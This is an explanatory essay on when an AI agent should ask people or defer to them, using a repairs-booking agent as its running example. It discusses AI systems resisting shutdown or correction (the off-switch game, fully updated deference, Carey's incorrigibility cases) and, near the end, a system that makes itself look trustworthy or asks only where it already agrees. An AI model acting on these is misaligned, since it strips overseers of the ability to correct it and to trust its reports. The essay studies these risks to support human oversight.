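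Let U be the value of an action to the person, with 0 for doing nothing. Without asking, the agent can act and get E[U], the average of U according to its own probabilities, or do nothing and get 0. If it asks a manager who allows only good actions, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. So

value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative if questions are free, because an agent that can make good use of information never loses by having it.

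Suppose a tenant reports a leak and the agent is considering sending a plumber without notice. The visit is worth +10 if the leak is an emergency and −20 if it isn't. If the probability of an emergency is 0.6, sending the plumber is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so an agent that can't ask should do nothing. An agent that asks first sends the plumber only in an emergency, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

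| Probability of an emergency | Best result without asking | Result of asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |

If the manager's time and the tenant's wait count as a loss of 2 per question, asking breaks even when the agent's estimate is 0.2 or 0.9. The agent should therefore ask at 0.6 but not at 0.95. As training moves more of its estimates outside that range, it asks less.

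The table includes only the gain from the current booking. If the manager's answer would settle twenty identical cases, the gain at 0.95 is 20, well above the cost of 2. A new agent should therefore ask more than the table suggests, because it can use the answers in many later bookings.

Managers also make mistakes. If the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking at 0.6 is still worth 4.6. But at 0.95 it yields 8.45, slightly less than the 8.5 the agent would get by acting alone, so even a free question would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its gain from waiting is

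σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worth more when the robot has little information and the person's decisions follow the real value closely.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that keeping a robot permanently unsure, so that it always asks, makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

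Their model also assumes that the person knows what each action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption, and in its model even an AI assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. The repairs agent might have a photo the manager hasn't seen, showing water running into a fuse box. Her refusal would then be weak evidence against the visit. The agent could remedy this by sending her the photo, but in the model, allowing a limited exchange of messages can make the AI defer *less*, because it opens up new strategies.

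### Which cases should go to a person?

In 1970 the pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow published a rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. A classifier should decline when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. In the leak example, a question costs 2 and an unnecessary visit costs 20, so an agent inclined to visit should ask if its chance of error exceeds 10 per cent, which matches the cut-off of 0.9. A missed emergency costs only 10, so an agent inclined to stay away should ask if the chance of an emergency exceeds 20 per cent.

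Chow's rule treats every question as equally useful. *Learning to defer* also takes into account how good the person is at each kind of case. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published an influential method that uses examples of the expert's own answers to train the classifier together with the rule for handing cases over. Ideally, the system hands over a case when the expert is more likely than the classifier to get it right. If the agent gets 85 per cent of boiler cases right and the managers get 95 per cent, it should pass those cases on. If it gets 80 per cent of damp reports right and the managers get 70, it should keep those, even though it is less sure of them than of the boiler cases.

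People's reliability can also change during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods assume it is fixed. Their system uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to hand over a case. They report better results than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. To use it, the repairs company would need somebody to check which of the manager's recent answers were wrong.

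Researchers have begun to build similar choices into agents. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model that sorts each action an agent proposes into execute, ask or refuse. The paper reports that this model outperforms those it was compared with, and that users can shift the balance between autonomy and safety by changing one threshold, without retraining. The option to refuse makes some questions unnecessary. If a landlord tells the agent to harass a tenant until she leaves, the agent can refuse without asking a manager whether that counts as reasonable notice. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person separately chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The agent is instructed to ask if the task is ambiguous, the action is risky or irreversible, or it is unsure how to interpret the request.

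All these methods depend on the agent's estimates of its own reliability. An agent following Chow's rule will not ask if it is 99 per cent confident in a wrong answer.

### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

A robot in the off-switch game defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI object that a capable system could instead prevent people from switching it off, study them until it has learned all it can, and then act on its own conclusions. They call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. This does no harm if the conclusions are right, but a system with wrong assumptions about people could learn everything available and still be wrong, and by then it would have no reason to defer. If it foresaw that it would have no reason to defer later, it might resist shutdown from the start.

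*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. This is evidence against blue paperclips, and letting the programmer switch it off may be better than guessing between the other two. But the AI would do better still, by its own standards, if it stayed on, found out which of the two was right and made as many as it could. People want none of these things, but the AI gave every other possibility a probability of zero, so no evidence could convince it of that.

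Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the gap themselves. In their model, the robot learns what the person wants only from her decision about the off switch. They warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to the objection in an exchange printed in the 2022 essay. He argued that a system could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth at the start. If they gave it a broad range of possibilities, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even if they left out the truth but included something only 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

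Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently state would end up very far from human values. If someone did find a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the system off, but a system whose rule was missing one line would not let anyone add it.

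The essay suggests that the two men disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem partly supports Yudkowsky, because it shows that observing behaviour can't correct a false assumption about how people's choices reflect what they want. But it doesn't show how large the resulting error would be. Yudkowsky's view that the error would destroy everything people value is a forecast, and the paperclip example assumes an absurdly narrow set of possibilities.

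The repairs company can avoid part of the problem by treating asking and obeying separately. An agent that has learned to recognise emergencies should ask about fewer of them, because asking is now less useful. But it should still stop when a manager tells it to, and the company shouldn't rely on the agent's own calculation to make it stop.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how this can go wrong in a simpler setting. A person gives a robot a series of orders, most of them good, and the robot works out from them what she wants. If its model of her is right, the ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly, because it can ignore her mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

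They then gave simulated robots the wrong list of things people might care about. A robot whose list was too short disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra items on its list obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than blind obedience. So designers who are unsure what matters to people should probably list too many things rather than too few.

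Suppose the repairs agent considers how soon a visit happens and how long it lasts, but cannot represent when a tenant sleeps. A manager keeps moving the night worker's visits from nine in the morning to four in the afternoon. The agent finds no benefit in these changes, so it treats them as mistakes and becomes confident enough to reverse them.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their experiment). For each order separately, it infers what the person would have to want for the order to make sense, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action on that basis. If it often wouldn't have, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing items and didn't harm the others.

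*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that would pass the test and still choose wrongly afterwards. During the trial period, the person repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the system represents both as the same action, so its predictions seem perfect. When the trial ends and the system starts choosing for itself, it performs the worse action every time.

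A repairs agent could make the same mistake if its calendar used a single entry, "attend", whether plumbers knock and wait or let themselves in with a key. The managers always tell plumbers to wait at the door. The agent records "attend" each time and correctly predicts "attend" for the next visit, but then sends the plumbers in with keys. More such records would make the agent more confident without correcting the mistake.

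Another of Carey's examples shows that an off switch may not help. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In one system in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and always takes it. The faulty system causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person gains at most 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty system's calculations give it no reason to obey.

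If the programmers instead force the system to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action first and then shutdown. This yields 1 with a working system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the forced shutdown fails if the system can find a way around the switch. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify, and should keep working even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

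He chose the numbers to make the point, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But his advice suits the repairs company well. A separate program that the agent can't edit could hold every booking for a few minutes and cancel any that a manager rejects, and it would need no information about what tenants want.

### Mistakes that nobody asks about

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, is unsure about 500 and asks the managers about those. Their answers will improve its performance on similar cases, but it gets no new labels for the other 9,500. If it has wrongly learned that tenants who don't reply to a message have agreed to a visit, it will never ask about those cases, and retraining on the managers' answers may never correct the mistake.

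An *audit sample* fills that gap. The company sends a person some cases at random, whether or not the agent is confident, so every kind of mistake has some chance of turning up. The auditor should make her own decision before seeing the agent's, or she may just agree with it. She should also find out from the tenants what happened at the flat, because the agent that sends plumbers in with keys has faultless records and only the tenants could tell her what is wrong.

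A small audit sample is quite weak evidence, however. If the company audits 1 per cent of its 10,000 decisions, the auditor sees 100. If the agent's error rate rises from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, it makes 500 mistakes a month instead of 200, but the auditor will see about five instead of two. Even if the rate stays at 2 per cent, she will see five or more by chance in about one month in twenty. If the company investigates only when she finds at least five, it will miss the increase about 44 per cent of the time.

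With 400 audited cases a month, the company would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 14 would go off needlessly in about 3 per cent of months and miss the increase in about 6 per cent. The company could also get 400 cases by pooling four months of the smaller sample, but the agent would have made about 1,200 extra mistakes by then.

Random samples are even weaker for small groups. If night workers account for 100 of the 10,000 bookings, a 1 per cent sample will contain one of them on average, and none in more than a third of months. The company could check half of the night workers' bookings, half of all unannounced entries and a smaller share of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, it would then weight each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection, so a booking with a one-in-a-hundred chance would count as a hundred bookings.

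The audits also have to continue, because what tenants consider reasonable can change after the agent has learned it.

### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of its requests for permission. It also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is plausible, but the acceptance rate doesn't establish it, because a perfectly careful user would accept just as many requests if 93 per cent of them were harmless.

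The repairs company could test its own managers by adding a few bookings that nobody should approve, such as a routine inspection at three in the morning, and counting how many get through. (A separate program should cancel the test bookings, in case a manager fails the test.)

A manager who approves everything makes asking worse than useless. At a probability of 0.6, if the agent in the leak example couldn't ask, it would do nothing and get 0. If it asks and the manager approves without reading, the plumber goes in and the average result is −2. Her approval may then enter the training data as evidence that the visit was a good idea. The agent would then become more confident and ask less, and it would appear reliable enough to act without asking.

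When the agent sends a manager 200 requests a day but only ten would benefit much from her judgement, she will probably catch more mistakes if it sends her just those ten. The audit sample can cover some of the other 190.

### How much independence do agents get in practice?

The usual proposal is to let an agent earn its independence. Because people can't approve every step of a long task, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting points at which a person must decide, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing these requirements as the agent proves reliable. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) adds that a person in authority should approve and document each increase in autonomy, and that spot checks should continue afterwards. That paper presents no data on how well this works, but the continued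 checks would show whether an agent still deserved its independence.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people have given an agent more independence of their own accord. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for those with around ten sessions. They seem to approve fewer individual actions but intervene when something goes wrong.

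Other factors may explain part of this. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who left. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check, because people can test code before they release it. In other work, stepping in only after something goes wrong may be too late. For example, a plumber may already have woken the tenant by the time the manager intervenes.

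On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It takes this pattern as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The pattern can't show how many mistakes Claude made without asking, which an audit sample would measure.

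People were sometimes less involved in harder work. In data from Anthropic's wider customers, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may be the ones who set such tasks. If so, the amount of oversight depends on both how convenient it is and how much a person's judgement would add.

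Anthropic's own staff provide the closest thing to direct evidence that an agent can need less help as it improves. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have become better at giving instructions, so this evidence is encouraging but far from conclusive.

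The repairs company could set a stricter standard by relaxing approval requirements separately for each kind of decision. It would rely only on audited cases, since managers may have stopped reading what they approve. If it audits 100 routine bookings a month, it needs three months without an error to match the confidence it gained from 300 faultless notices in the optimisation test. It would need a separate record for unannounced entries, because a thousand correctly booked tap repairs provide very little evidence about when a plumber may use the key.

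## How should a system defer when the limit is principled, or when nobody knows?

The tenant in flat 7 has said yes to the last forty visits, so the agent can predict fairly confidently that she will say yes to the next one. If it sends a plumber in on that prediction, she still hasn't agreed to the visit. Better predictions let an agent ask for information less often, but a person's answer can also be a decision, as it is when the tenant gives permission.

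### Two reasons to ask

An agent may ask a tenant something because she may know what it doesn't, such as whether a leak has stopped, and then her answer is evidence. Or it may ask because her answer would itself change the situation, by settling a question or giving permission. The test for which reason applies is whether the agent would still need to ask if it could predict her answer perfectly. It would no longer need to ask whether the leak had stopped, but it would still need her permission to come in.

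Both reasons apply to a jury. The jurors have to work out whether the defendant did it, and software might one day do that better. But a guilty verdict also convicts him, which even a perfect forecast of that verdict would not do. An English judge may direct a jury to acquit but never to convict, however clear the evidence.

Doctors face the same question about patients who can't speak for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that in 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from traits such as age and religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* defends a later proposal to use information about the individual patient. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, explains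 why they might disagree about such tools. A better predictor helps if a doctor thinks autonomy means that decisions fit the patient's preferences. But a doctor who thinks it means that patients make their own decisions would see both prediction and asking the relatives as futile, since neither restores the patient's ability to decide.

These tools are for patients who can't say what they want. A doctor who used one on a patient who was awake would be treating her without her consent. Similarly, if water is coming through a ceiling and the tenant isn't answering her phone, a good guess at what she would want may be the best the agent can do. If the agent can reach her, it should ask.

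Lawyers have a related dispute about whether machines should replace human decision-makers. Cox (2026) calls the two sides "machinists", who argue that machines make better decisions, and "humanists", who value a person's ability to explain a decision. Better decisions are a strong reason to replace people if we need only their knowledge, but a much weaker one if we need their permission. A housing manager, for example, may be an excellent judge of leaks, but she can't consent on a tenant's behalf. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, note that people can play many different roles in overseeing a system, and warn against adding a person carelessly.

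### Chang's proposal: hand over the hard choices

Ruth Chang argues that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines recognise such *hard choices* and involve people in them. Wang (2025) quotes her in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* as saying that the machine should halt and wait for human input.

Chang thinks that something about the options in a hard choice rules out choosing at random, whereas nothing about them does when a machine is uncertain, can't compare its options or faces a vague concept. In a hard choice, a person can *commit* to one option and so give herself reasons she did not have before. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she gives the example of someone torn between law and philosophy, who has more reason to be a philosopher after committing to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren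 (2023) agree that robots cannot exercise this power.

Chang accepts that a machine might predict what we would commit to. But she argues, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, that the machine's values and a person's will diverge unless the person actually commits. If she is right, the machine still has this reason to ask the person, however well it predicts. Cherwell's interviewer objected that a machine would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be perfectly good, but the child would become the person the parents wanted.

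This is persuasive about careers and marriages. But the company doesn't need Chang's theory to see why it should ask a tenant to choose between one long day of bathroom repairs and four short visits. She lives there, so she should have a say even if one plan would be slightly better for her. If two plumbers are on a par for fixing a tap, though, few people would mind if the agent picked one at random. For minor choices, such as between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, Wang also rejects Chang's rule against flipping a coin. How much is at stake and who has a claim to decide probably matter more than whether the options are on a par.

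The agent would also have to recognise a hard choice, which Wang argues agents designed as optimisers can't do. A single score can't represent a hard choice. Listing the options that no other option beats on every score leaves easy choices unranked too, as with the tenant's bathroom plans, so it doesn't distinguish them from hard ones.

Wang's remedy resembles the range of weights for those plans. The agent would use several reward models with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard if they disagreed. However, the models would also disagree if there were one correct weighting and the developers didn't know it. Wang thinks this difference matters, but accepts that it doesn't show in behaviour. So the company would know when to ask, but not whether it was asking for information or for a decision.

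Chang's team is working on a version for recruitment. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes it as a one-year project with simplified "toy" models. The system flags a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee's answer shapes both the outcome and the algorithm from then on. Someone should check that the committee intends its answer to apply to later candidates, since it may have meant to commit itself only in this case.

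The proposal works best when it is clear whose choice it is. When a landlord and a tenant disagree about six visits in a month, handing the choice to "a human" doesn't specify which person should decide.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied how people work together under incomplete agreements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply their findings to AI. A *complete contingent contract* would state what a worker receives for every action in every situation. In practice, people can't foresee every situation, careful drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some relevant facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect a third party to fill it later with better information. A tenancy agreement that promises "reasonable notice" leaves such a gap for a court.

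Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers' reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. In their main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so law and custom in effect add terms to her contract.

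A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough. If the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind if the vase broke, unless the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming in a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would instead build systems that can predict how a community would judge an action and count the community's disapproval against it.

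Such a system would help the repairs agent avoid many blunders, but a prediction of a court's ruling doesn't bind the landlord the way the ruling does. Communities also fail to punish some wrongs. If a night worker never complains and nobody else notices, an agent that avoids only what people punish will keep waking him up.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still needs the authority to decide. One result in contract economics is that joint profit is highest when this authority goes to the party whose unwritten decisions affect profit most. That may be a good way to run a firm, but a tenant's authority over who enters her home doesn't depend on whether it raises anyone's profit.

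Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs, so they mislead customers about what needs repairing. Economists have shown that when a reward for something easy to measure draws effort away from something that is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward. The company may therefore want to reward the agent less for completed repairs until it can find out how tenants feel about the visits.

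Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. They see the remaining gaps partly as a chance for the people affected to help decide what a system should do. They offer more a direction than a method, and deliberately leave the technical details to later research.

### Three objections

People often make bad decisions. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites an earlier experiment, in which software distinguished lies from truth 69 per cent of the time, as evidence that human involvement doesn't automatically improve decisions.

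*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for one way of combining people with a system. A person and the system judge a case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability h, the system is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the combination is right with probability

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

Suppose the agent judges emergencies correctly 90 per cent of the time. Combining its judgement with that of managers who are right 80 per cent of the time raises accuracy to 92.8 per cent, but if the managers are right 70 per cent of the time, accuracy falls to 86.8 per cent and the company would do better to let the agent decide alone. Involving the managers improves accuracy only if they are right more than 75 per cent of the time.

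This is a strong objection to asking managers about leaks. It is much weaker when the agent needs a tenant's permission, because people are entitled to make poor choices about their own homes. Her authority has limits, though, and her refusal shouldn't keep the plumber out if her leak is flooding the flat below.

Spizzirri also objects that asking doesn't scale, and Wang adds that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous as well as pointless. But people don't have to decide every case separately. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies and showed how each would affect deaths, travel and regional inequality. Policymakers choose a policy, and a formula then ranks the patients for each organ. Similarly, a tenant could tell the agent once that plumbers may come on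 weekday afternoons, up to twice a month, and that it should ask about anything else. She should be able to change these instructions at any time, since she may not have foreseen what she was agreeing to.

The third objection is that a default is also a decision. While the agent waits for an answer about a broken boiler, the tenant is cold. If it books no more visits until everyone agrees what is respectful, tenants who dislike visits get their way at the expense of those with leaking taps. No default is neutral, so people should choose defaults openly. For a broken boiler in January, the default could be to offer the earliest slot and let the tenant refuse. For using a key, it could be to wait outside unless there is an emergency.

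In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that it is sometimes good to let machines make such choices and leave no person fully responsible for them. A manager with one plumber and two freezing households might be glad to leave the choice to the agent, but the household that waits until Monday would probably prefer to have someone to complain to.

### Is it worth finding out which limit applies?

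Often nobody knows whether a limit is temporary or principled. The company then has to decide whether to pay for a study that might let the agent take over some of the decisions.

Suppose human review costs £50,000 a year. A study would cost £60,000. If the limit is temporary, the study would save £40,000 a year for five years, or £200,000. The other £10,000 a year would pay for audits. If the limit is principled, the study saves nothing. With p as the probability that the limit is temporary, and ignoring interest, the study pays if

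200,000p > 60,000

which means that p must exceed 30 per cent.

But the study could also give the wrong answer. Suppose that if the limit is principled, there is a 10 per cent chance that the company wrongly concludes it has solved the problem, at a cost of £300,000 in compensation, legal fees and harm to tenants. This adds an expected cost of £30,000 whenever the limit is principled, so the study pays if

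200,000p > 60,000 + 30,000(1 − p)

The threshold rises to 90,000/230,000, or about 39 per cent. The managers only have to judge whether p is above or below the threshold, using evidence such as learning curves and repeated questions to tenants.

Changing the assumptions can move the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Study pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| The study never gives a false all-clear | 30% |
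| It has a 10% chance of a false all-clear costing £300,000 | 39% |
| The same, but a review after one year catches the mistake and limits the cost to £60,000 | 32% |
| A false all-clear costs £300,000, but half of the reviews would have to continue because they obtain permission | 69% |

The last row shows why the company should separate the two reasons for asking before it calculates the saving. If half of the expected saving comes from no longer asking tenants for permission, the company can't count that half, however well the agent learns to predict their answers.

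The calculation also doesn't show that the company keeps the savings while tenants bear some of the harm from a mistake. A company that left out this harm would set its threshold too low.

### What to do while nobody knows

The company should keep asking until it has good evidence that it can stop. Danaher might object in cases where he thinks machines should relieve people of a choice. Anyone who is confident that the limit is temporary will think this wastes money, and they may be right about emergencies if the managers are less accurate than the agent. In that case, the company should replace or retrain the reviewers before it concludes that no review is needed.

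It should also *record why it asked and why the person answered as she did*. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over. A model trained only on the choice may learn a preference that nobody had. Busy managers will resist the extra form, and lawyers may worry about what the notes would reveal in court. A few fixed options, such as "I knew something the agent didn't" and "this was my decision to make", would make the form quicker to fill in but wouldn't resolve the legal worry.

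If the company wants to give the agent more freedom, it should *test on reversible cases first*. The agent could choose between two afternoon slots that a tenant can change with one message, long before it decides when to use a key. A cheap trial can also show whether the full study is worthwhile. Suppose p is 35 per cent, so the study would lose £9,500 on average, using the figures above. A £5,000 trial goes well 80 per cent of the time if the limit is temporary and 30 per cent of the time if it is principled. After a good result, p rises to about 59 per cent. If the company runs the study only after a good trial, and the study's errors are independent of the trial's, it gains about £17,000 on average after paying for the trial.

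Those who worry most about powerful AI, such as Yudkowsky, could reply that success in reversible cases is weak evidence about the irreversible ones that matter most. This is a serious problem for a system that might behave differently once nobody can stop it. It is less serious for a system that books plumbers, but some visits that look reversible aren't, because cancelling a booking can't restore the sleep a night worker has already lost.

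Every decision to stop asking, or to go on asking, should have a review date. Spizzirri would say that a specification fixed between reviews is still closed. Some managers will call the reviews a formality, and they will be right unless someone with the power to reverse the decision sees new evidence, including audited cases and complaints. Tenants, by contrast, may object because they want rules that don't change every year.

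Finally, people, not the system, should decide when to reclassify a limit. The agent can report that its predictions have matched the tenants' answers for a year, but it shouldn't conclude that it no longer needs to ask. It might be wrong about why it asks, and a more strategic system could make itself look trustworthy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider treating a system's willingness to ask as a sign of alignment, but warn that the system could ask mainly where it already agrees with people and stay silent where it disagrees.

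A machinist would object that the system may have better evidence than its reviewers, but that is a reason for it to show them the evidence. Russell might think a well-designed assistant doesn't need the rule, because it would keep asking while it was unsure. Yudkowsky would probably find the rule inadequate, because a capable enough system could manipulate whoever makes the decision. Chang would reject reclassifying a hard choice because of better predictions alone.

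It also matters who decides. The managers benefit if the agent asks less, so tenants should be able to challenge the change. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) draw on Chang's work to argue that a system's development should include ways to dissent. They treat the underlying problem as vagueness, which Chang distinguishes from a hard choice, but on either view tenants would need a way to object.

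### Four questions for the repairs agent

The company can now decide how the agent should handle each kind of question:

| Question | Main reason to ask | Who answers | When the agent can stop asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this leak an emergency? | To learn | A manager | When audits show that it judges such leaks at least as well as the managers |
| May a plumber use the key to flat 7? | To get permission | The tenant | When she has given standing permission, and only until she withdraws it |
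| Does a group-chat message count as notice? | To settle the rule | The tenants and landlord, by an agreed procedure | Once they have decided, until the next review |
| Are six visits in a month respectful? | Unclear | Each tenant for her own flat, with an outside mediator for disputes | Not yet |

The managers might put p at 80 per cent for emergencies, which is above the 39 per cent threshold, so a study would gain £94,000 on average. They might put it at 20 per cent for respectful visits, where the same study would lose £44,000 on average. The company should therefore study emergencies first and use cheap trials for the rest, such as asking tenants who object to a fourth visit whether an afternoon slot would change their minds.

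If it would, the agent can learn each tenant's hours. If some tenants still object, the agent should ask them before booking a fourth visit, even when it is nearly certain of their answer. It could combine two small repairs into one visit to ask less often.
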